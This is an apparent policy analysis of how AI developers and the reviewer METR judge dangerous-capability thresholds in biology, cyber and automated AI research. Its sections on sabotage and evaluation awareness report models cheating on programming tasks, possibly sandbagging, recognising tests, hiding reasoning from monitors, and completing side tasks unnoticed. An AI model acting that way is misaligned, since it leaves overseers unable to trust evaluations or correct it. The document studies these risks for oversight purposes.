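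The finding on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model in the same report, deserves at least as much scrutiny, because it allowed a release with lighter protections. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70-fold. On the long virology tasks it scored 55 and 63.5 per cent, in the middle zone where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic still found the model below the threshold. It acknowledged that the uplift results were preliminary and came from an earlier, probably less capable version of the model, but did not expect further testing to change that conclusion.

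### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out long tasks, and treated it as having High capability in biology. OpenAI acknowledged in its model report, *ChatGPT Agent*, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without protections against such harm.

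OpenAI mostly compared the model with human experts and did not give a score that would have ruled the ability out.

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent beat the human average of 40 per cent. So did every other model OpenAI listed, including the much older GPT-4o.
- On questions about laboratory know-how that is hard to find in print, it beat the 80th-percentile expert (63 per cent) but not the experts' consensus (80 per cent).
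- On 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model but worse than the median expert (42 per cent).

The protocol questions also show how easily a result near a threshold can change. OpenAI had reported a score of 43 per cent for its o3 model, one point above the median expert. After it did more to stop models from scoring well by looking up the answers, the same model scored below the same expert median.

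OpenAI also hired outside testers. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, chose ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But midway through SecureBio's work, the product apparently changed, and the agent began answering after about 15 seconds instead of researching at length. Its scores on the questions SecureBio was then testing fell below o3's. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but the agent's full ability on those questions remains unknown.

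Seven more experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers from other fields. They expected beginners to need practical skills as well, and found errors that could waste months of work even for someone with some experience.

OpenAI justified the classification by saying that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together move a model over the threshold. This is a good argument, much like the one for a fixed 2021 baseline, but it raises the question of why OpenAI had placed o3 below the threshold three months earlier. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI never explained why this didn't amount to meaningful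 help. It also finds it very unclear what test result would have worried the company.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the caution of the same decision as a model for the industry, whereas the critic was judging the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's caution was sensible, but because it had not stated where the line was, outsiders could not have predicted the decision and cannot use it to predict the next one. When GPT-5 followed in August, OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeated the explanation almost word for word.

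### Gemini 2.5 Pro

According to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for helping cyber attackers but did not reach the dangerous level itself. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The institute describes the test as eight challenges covering reconnaissance, tool development, tool use, and operational security (avoiding detection).

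Of these cases, this one comes closest to a safety buffer working as intended, because crossing the early-warning line had a consequence. Once a model crosses that line, the company has to make the harder judgement of whether the model is still below the dangerous level. The early-warning test can no longer show that, so the company needs other evidence.

In biology, Google placed the model below even the alert threshold, based on multiple-choice tests and experts' qualitative assessment of open-ended answers. Ho and Berg estimated that automatically graded question sets made up about 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's biology evaluations, compared with 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 40 per cent of Anthropic's. Anthropic used some of the same question sets as Google on Opus 4, and could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold. The two companies' thresholds differ, so both findings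 may be right, but readers can't tell from the scores why the companies reached different conclusions.

### Releases in 2026

OpenAI's cyber ratings for its models rose from below High to Critical in less than fourteen months. It found ChatGPT agent below High and no better at hacking than o3. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cyber, again as a precaution. This was its first launch at that level. Its 7 August finding that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra became a confirmed Critical rating on 1 September, less than four weeks later.

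The uncertainty lasted much longer in biology than in cyber. Fourteen months after Opus 4's launch, Anthropic was still "treating" a new model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help with known weapons. The difference probably has more to do with the subject than with the companies, since testers can observe hacking directly but not weapon-making.

Anthropic's findings on novel weapons came to depend more on judgement. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the model report, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under its rewritten policy, which puts less weight on scores that rule an ability in or out. The company judged that catastrophic risks remained low, but the model did so well that many of the tests could no longer support a conclusion.

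In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. These findings can both be true because the threshold, at least as worded in July, is about replacing specialists. A team might get a great deal of help from Mythos 5 and still have to recruit a virologist. Without a published test score for how well the model can replace such specialists, outsiders cannot tell how close it came to the threshold.

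Anthropic found in July that Opus 5 did not have the novel-weapons ability either, and that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. Comparing a model with its predecessor is quick and often reasonable, but any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5. In its Opus 4 report, Anthropic had warned about relying on such comparisons.

### Safeguards first, classification second

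Anthropic and OpenAI each had safeguards ready when they made their first precautionary classification in biology. Anthropic has explained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released before Opus 4, was below the threshold but improving, so the company decided to add the stronger protections to its next leading model whether or not tests showed it needed them. It wanted to be ready and to start learning from practice. Safeguards take a long time to build, so a company that waits for proof before starting will be late. On this account, a careful developer's safeguards and its first precautionary classification would naturally arrive together.

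The dates also fit a less flattering explanation, that a company benefits most from a low finding when it has no safeguards yet. Once the safeguards exist, classifying a model at the higher level is much less of a burden and wins praise. Some burden remains, because Anthropic's screening models require some extra computing and sometimes block legitimate users.

The best evidence for this account is o3, which OpenAI released without a High classification and later counted among the models "on the cusp", but this evidence is fairly weak. SecureBio found that the agent's ability to combine many sources gave it some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker, so OpenAI had a real reason to treat it differently from o3. Astra also counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, since the company announced its doubts weeks before the model came out. More persuasive evidence would be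 a biology case in which a company classified a finished model as dangerous and then held it back because its safeguards weren't ready.

Precautionary wording can also make it unclear when other duties fall due. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article by a freelance journalist, argued when Opus 4 came out that Anthropic may have abandoned one of its earliest promises, about the next level up, ASL-4. If a promise takes effect when a model reaches ASL-3, a company that treats a model as ASL-3 only as a precaution could argue that the promise isn't due yet. A framework can prevent this by stating that a precautionary classification triggers every duty that a confirmed one would.

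### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates a dangerous model from a harmless one. People use the word in two ways. Anthropic called the image-based virology test saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the human experts. Ho and Berg use it to mean that scores are approaching the maximum, and they identified the same test as the one common biology benchmark that was not largely saturated. In their sense, the test could still measure improvement after models had beaten the experts.

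Anthropic had set its cutoff for this test at the experts' average score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded it, but the company still considered the model far enough below the biology threshold to release with ordinary protections.

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology test is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous. In one popular set of questions, for example, models must find errors that the designers planted in published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A model might therefore do very well on these questions and still be little use to anyone trying to grow a virus.

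But the same reasoning is convenient for a developer, because if it accepts a test as reassurance while its models fail and dismisses the test once they pass, no score can count against a model. A developer can avoid this by introducing a harder test, and stating what score would indicate that a model has reached the threshold, before the next model arrives. OpenAI did part of this for cyber in 2025. It dropped hacking challenges that had become trivial and added newer ones, and models scored roughly 30 to 50 per cent lower on the new set. It also reran two older models so that readers could compare them with ChatGPT agent. But when it published the new set, it didn't state what score would indicate High.

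### When experts overrule the scores

Anthropic's judgements did not always favour the company. In the Opus 4 uplift trial, the score was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic added protections anyway. On one set of virology tasks, the model scored 83 per cent, above the 80 per cent line for ruling the ability in, but Anthropic did not declare that the model had it. Both decisions make sense if the scores are rough indications of an ability that nobody can measure directly. An expert who has seen a model make fatal errors in conversation has evidence that the score does not include.

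Scores had the least influence on findings about higher thresholds, which would have required further measures if crossed. One of Anthropic's 2025 tests for ASL-4 used unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10 per cent, and Opus 4 averaged 45 per cent. Anthropic had no clear cutoff score for this test. It treated the result as weak evidence that the model was below ASL-4, because the previous model had scored about the same.

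Opus 4's score rose to 81 per cent when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question instead of the average. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is sound, and Anthropic published both figures so that readers could disagree. A developer that wanted a low result could publish only the average, and readers wouldn't know about the higher score.

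### A trial in a real laboratory

A randomized trial published in February 2026 tested how much these written results matter in practice by giving 153 novices a series of hands-on laboratory tasks. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2 per cent succeeded on the main outcome, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who could not.

Models of that period were beating experts on written virology questions, and Opus 4 had more than doubled novices' scores for planning, but in the laboratory the group with AI did no better than the group without it. The threshold concerns what a beginner can do with a model's help, which evidently depends on more than the knowledge that benchmarks measure. It also takes manual skill, patience and the ability to notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

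The models may still have helped. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people in the AI group and 5 of 76 in the other, so one more success in the AI group would have made the numbers of successes equal. By a rough calculation, a trial this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, about seven times in ten. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect but poor evidence against the moderate effect Mara and Tom were arguing about.

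Ho and Berg had anticipated other difficulties with laboratory trials. A trial can exaggerate the help a model gives if the tasks are too easy or the organizers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It can also understate the help, because real attackers may have more time and determination than volunteers. The models in this trial were a generation or more behind those that Anthropic and OpenAI were assessing by the summer of 2026. The trial did not include Mythos 5, so its result does not show that Mythos 5 is harmless.

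### Results that leave no record

We know about all these cases because a company published something. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since February 2024 to test its models for nuclear and radiological risks, but it does not publish the results. The agency gives the company only high-level measures and guidance. Secrecy about nuclear weapons is understandable, but nobody can tell from the model reports whether any Claude model came close to a nuclear or radiological threshold.

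Other companies published much less. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help attackers, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company gave no methods and no classification under its framework. The institute found no mention of biology or cyber tests for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Ho and Berg could find the impossible fivefold line only because Anthropic had published it. Outsiders can't find such errors if a developer doesn't publish its lines, so the number of known flaws in a company's reports is a bad guide to how carefully it tests.

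Even the most detailed reports leave out what happened before the final version. If a company found a model over a threshold and decided not to release it, its framework would have worked, but there might be no model report to show it. Another company might repeat a test with small changes until the score fell below the threshold, then publish only the last score. To outsiders, neither company would appear to have ever had a model over the threshold.

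## Outside reviews of reports near the AI research threshold

A tester can find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by giving it a network to attack. There is no comparable test for whether AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, because the answer depends on how the company has worked over several years. The evidence is spread across internal test scores, code and staff opinions, and much of it is a trade secret. Readers therefore have to take more on trust here than in biology or cyber, and a reviewer who can see internal material has more to add. Most of the public reviews so far come from one group, METR, and concern one company, Anthropic.

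### Measuring research from the inside

The simplest way to find out how much AI contributes is to ask the researchers, who know the work but may misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. Running randomized trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity left METR sceptical that people answer such questions accurately.

A company can also measure output, such as the amount of code its staff produce. But AI makes code easier to write, so staff may write much more of it without learning much more from it. Coding is also only part of research. If it takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can do at most twice as much research. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to estimate from Anthropic's code figures how much its research had sped up. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

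Anthropic also has its own models rate how much of its R&D work AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the resulting index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. The share of work at that level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work.

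Even if the ratings are right, they don't show how much AI speeds up research. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). But AI has at least a collaborative role in more than 90 per cent of the work, and the index doesn't measure how much time that saves.

### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote in its risk report for that month that none of them believed the model met the threshold. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low.

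Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other internal material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic would have got the same unanimous result if all sixteen people had put the chance at 40 per cent.

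At first, three employees answered that the replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. Because Anthropic followed up only with these five, no one would have found out if someone who answered "unlikely" had also misunderstood the question. The follow-up could therefore only lower the number of worrying answers.

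The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Its title and opening line told employees that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original risk report. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

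The conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the evidence offered for it. The additional evidence also came too late to inform the release. METR published its review on 8 May, about three months after the model came out, and months of public use could only be observed after launch.

METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the danger. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but progress could speed up dramatically before that point. AI systems might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. The threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers this case, because doubling the pace of progress can count even if people remain in charge.

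METR suggested easy fixes for Anthropic's survey: letting employees give any percentage, surveying more of them and using neutral wording. It also recommended tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient the company's algorithms are becoming and how much it spends on research.

### Why two reviews exist in two versions

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6, first the one on sabotage and later the one on automated research, and published each review in an original and an updated version. It had shared a draft of each review with Anthropic, which had either revised its report or was expected to. The original version covers the report as METR received it, and the updated version accounts for the changes. METR (2026) recommends the original to readers.

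METR removed two criticisms from the updated version of the automated-research review. The more serious one concerned a counting error. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct count was fifteen people who thought the chance was below 50 per cent and one who hadn't answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, since the survey had asked only about modest ones. Neither change affected METR's verdict.

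After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones from the second version of its sabotage review, along with a point the two organisations had already settled in private. One of the significant criticisms was that Anthropic hadn't clearly stated, ideally in a testable form, what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

Anthropic responded to these reviews mainly by revising its text. This improved the reports but made them harder to judge, because anyone who reads only the final version will credit the company for corrections that an outsider prompted. Readers know about the miscounted answer because METR published its original review and listed in the updated version what it had removed. In a 2025 review, METR noted that an earlier draft had contained 6 significant and 17 minor criticisms, compared with 3 and 9 in the published version,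 but it did not include the original list.

### The sabotage reviews

In a sabotage risk report, Anthropic argues that its models won't act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting safety research or leaving hidden flaws in the company's code. Sabotage is a different danger from fast research, but a model that does more of the research has more chances to sabotage it. For both dangers, the company needs an upper limit on what the model can do alone.

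The first of these reports covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that the risk was very low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had read the unredacted report and an internal Anthropic review of it. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that no one had trained the model to hide an ability and that METR knew of every special tool that would make the model more capable.

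One item on the list concerned the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalizes a model for suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to stop writing it down while behaving the same way. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report. Readers could not have found this problem from the published text, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have known about it until METR asked.

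METR wanted to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from Opus 4's predecessor to Opus 4. It acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

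The Opus 4.6 report got a more mixed response. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found weaknesses in the reasoning in several places. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's alignment assessment, the set of tests and monitoring meant to reveal such goals.

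METR mainly doubted whether the assessment was sensitive enough to catch severe misbehaviour, because it had missed several milder kinds that METR knew about. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of long programming tasks. That was probably over twice the previous model's rate, though METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous.

METR's second objection was to the same survey of 16 employees, which was also the main evidence here for a limit on what the model could do alone. METR doubted that the survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability and thought better tests were still feasible.

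Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment measured whether Opus 4.6 could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and the published score probably overstated how well the model did. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

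### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, led to METR's main doubt about the Opus 4.6 assessment and to one of METR's significant criticisms in 2025.

When testers rule out a dangerous ability or tendency because they didn't find it, their conclusion is only as strong as their chance of finding it if it were there. A model that recognizes a test can reduce that chance. It might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well during a test of its conduct and differently elsewhere.

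To see how much difference this can make, let $p$ be the testers' estimate, before testing, of the chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. Let $d$ be the chance that the tests would expose the tendency if it existed, and assume that a harmless model always passes. After a pass, the remaining chance of danger is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous ($p$) and that testing has a 90 per cent chance of catching a dangerous model ($d$). A pass then lowers the chance of danger to about 0.5 per cent. If a dangerous model would recognise the testing half the time and behave safely whenever it did, $d$ would fall to 45 per cent, and a pass would lower the chance of danger only to about 2.8 per cent. If it would always recognise the testing, the chance would still be 5 per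 cent after a pass. In practice, nobody knows the real value of $d$.

Opus 4.6 shows why it is hard to estimate how well a model recognizes tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor, but other analysis suggested that it could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly found that the new model raised the subject less often but was better at recognizing a test when asked.

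Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent the model's awareness of being tested. The model then became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions, so the ordinary tests may have made it look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic also offered a more innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes an attempt at misuse. In that case, it would be just as careful with a real attacker.

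Anthropic looked for sandbagging by having an older Claude model grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations for signs of deliberate failure. Researchers then checked the suspicious ones by hand and found no explicit sandbagging, but the company acknowledged that this check could easily miss a subtle case in which the model never wrote down what it was doing. Zvi suggests that comparing related abilities is a better defence, because a model that is excellent at ordinary biology but oddly weak at the dangerous parts would attract attention.

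Evidence from real use is less vulnerable to this problem because real use contains fewer signs of a test. This may partly explain why METR gave so much weight to weeks or months of public deployment without a major incident. It is also some reason to survey employees who use a model for their daily work, despite the flaws in Anthropic's survey.

### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

METR's spring reviews did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that came next. The threshold had also changed by the time of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In February, a model met it if it could do a junior researcher's job. Under the July policy, models met it if they could replace the whole research staff or if progress had doubled in speed. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) that Anthropic said in August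 it did not believe its models had reached the new threshold.

The company's later statements put it closer to the threshold. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the model report for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that in early November Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of such a filing, which may have encouraged candour, although the evidence had also grown stronger since August.

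In the same week, METR published two documents based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured the pace itself, using Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered other evidence, and its best guess was that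 the pace had doubled, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

Outsiders would have had trouble finding this themselves. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models, all more capable than anything the public had seen. These models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Zvi points out that someone with only the public models could still make that argument.

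### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed". The case is good but not conclusive, partly because the policy sets several conditions. Automation must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, which fits METR's 80 per cent. The trend must look likely to accelerate further, and METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to prevent this. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic had sustained without significant help from AI. The measured pace was 1.9 times that of METR's comparison period, but the interval extends well above and below 2, and AI may already have been giving some help during that period.

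The remaining condition is that progress be twice as fast as it would be now without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI it would still have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate. Actual progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as that (2 ÷ 1.2). By this rough calculation, Anthropic could argue that it was still below the threshold. Someone who thinks research would have slowed without AI, because the easy discoveries are gone, would get a higher number. People could therefore agree on the measurements and still disagree about the finding, as with Mara and Tom's trial.

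Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra shows how this estimate could be consistent with a twofold speedup.

She treats a model's overall capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. On a logarithmic scale their growth rates add up. If $g_C$ is the growth rate of computing power and $g_M$ that of the methods, the total is $g_C + g_M$. For the total to double while $g_C$ stays the same, the methods have to improve at a rate of $2(g_C + g_M) - g_C$, which is faster than before by a factor of

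$$\frac{2g_M + g_C}{g_M} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_M}.$$

If computing power and the methods used to grow equally fast, the methods must now improve three times as fast as before. If computing power grew half as fast as the methods, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, which Cotra assumes matters about as much as labour. In her simple economic model, output then rises only with the square root of labour, so the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in output. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3 for the methods, which gives 4 to 9 for labour. Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, she raises her estimate for today to perhaps 10.

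Cotra says her estimate agrees surprisingly well with what the staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence because her estimate depends on rough assumptions and METR has good reasons to distrust people's judgements of their own productivity. The calculation does show that a company could not apply its threshold by asking researchers whether they feel twice as productive, because they would probably pass that point long before overall progress had doubled.

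METR's own tests of released models face a related difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported later in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### What Anthropic kept back

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included METR's reasons for attributing 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. METR could say when a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with full access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers partly disagreed.

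Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and one of the two people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, replied for the company. In 2023 he had warned about the temptation to make tests too easy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and increased the risk by showing other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would report on the pace of progress and on where it stood against its policy.

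His argument is serious, and it applies more to this threshold than to most. A biology report can usually describe how well a model did without explaining how to build a better one, but evidence of what makes AI research faster is close to a set of instructions for doing it. Still, it is awkward that the company with the most to lose from disclosure decides what is too dangerous to disclose. Anthropic could have shown the redacted passages to a second reviewer, who could have said, without making them public, whether they supported METR's conclusions.

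### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

OpenAI calls the corresponding category AI self-improvement. Its High level, which means giving every researcher the help of a strong engineer, is closer to Anthropic's question from February than to the doubling in the July policy. OpenAI would need much the same evidence as Anthropic for its Critical level, because that level can also depend on a sustained increase in the speed of progress.

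OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher that could advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. This is a product target, and it doesn't show how close today's models are to High or Critical. METR's November assessment covered only Anthropic, so a doubling at Anthropic is not evidence of how fast OpenAI is moving. Less has come out about OpenAI, but that doesn't mean it is further from danger.

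### The terms of the reviews

METR negotiated unusually good access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models and read those models' raw reasoning. In return, each company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. The companies could not veto the final report, but they could remove or anonymize their own non-public information, and METR mentioned such changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

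METR acknowledged that needing the companies' cooperation affected what it published. It objected only to fairly serious redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. These choices are reasonable for a reviewer that wants the companies to take part again, but they make the report less useful to anyone deciding which company to trust.

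The terms have not improved steadily. In the spring METR hoped to end the companies' general right to veto its reviews. But Anthropic still had that right when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had begun the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for evaluators, and they expected later reviews to have different terms.

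| Published | Subject | What METR saw | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage report, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Check it for confidential material; made no changes |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redact or veto; METR reworded one point |
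| May 2026 | February risk report, automated research | Supplementary document, survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups | Redact or veto; made no redactions |
| May 2026 | Internal AI use at four companies | Internal models with raw reasoning, information on use and monitoring | Redact its own information or withdraw silently; no veto |
| October 2026 | August risk report, misalignment | The internal report only | Redact or veto; made no redactions |
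| November 2026 | August risk report, automated research; pace of research | Private report, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Redact; removed most of the key evidence |

METR also has an agreement to investigate the incidents in which Claude models reached real systems on the internet during misconfigured tests. Anthropic says its employees may share confidential information with the investigators, and that the first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not seem to have published its findings yet.

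### What a handful of invited reviews can show

The reviews show that an outsider with internal access can find errors that readers of the published report could not. METR found a miscounted survey answer, and its questions led Anthropic to discover a mistaken belief about its own training. The reviews also show that Anthropic will allow some criticism. It did not use its veto to stop METR from publishing the judgment that a report failed to support its conclusion.

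The outside reviews are weaker evidence that the reports are sound in general. METR did not review the biology and chemistry sections of the February report. It relied on Anthropic for many facts, and it could not have published a review of a company that refused to take part or withdrew silently. Companies with better reports may also be more willing to have them reviewed, so the published reviews may make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

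The choice of reviewer also matters. METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but the companies provide the model access it needs for its research. A second reviewer with the same material might notice different things. Other outsiders have usually had less to work with. The UK institute, for example, tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not. METR's reviews of that report happened because Anthropic wanted them.

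In its published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR has agreed that the risk was low but has often criticized the argument. The risk may have been low each time, but a reviewer and a company can also agree on that more easily than on whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk but disagreed about the threshold, which determines what the company has to do.

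Anthropic's reports have more known flaws than its competitors' partly because Anthropic let outside reviewers look for them. If openness mainly brings bad publicity, other companies have a reason to refuse outside review. Readers comparing companies should therefore count a critical review in favour of the developer that allowed it, even when the criticism is justified.

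## Studies that score the published reports

The studies in this section grade what companies wrote about actual models, whereas Stelling and colleagues applied their 65 criteria to the companies' promises. A scoring study needs only the published reports and a checklist, so a few people can grade many companies in the same way, including companies that would never invite a reviewer in. But the graders see only what each company chose to publish, whereas METR found a miscounted survey answer because Anthropic gave it unpublished material.

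### A checklist for biology and chemistry tests

The most detailed checklist is STREAM, a standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its first version in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. This version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) related to chemical and biological weapons, and has 28 criteria in six categories.

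| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule the dangerous ability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, with which prompts, tools and safeguards |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, with a margin of error |
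| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did, or why there is no comparison with them |
| Interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed the conclusion |

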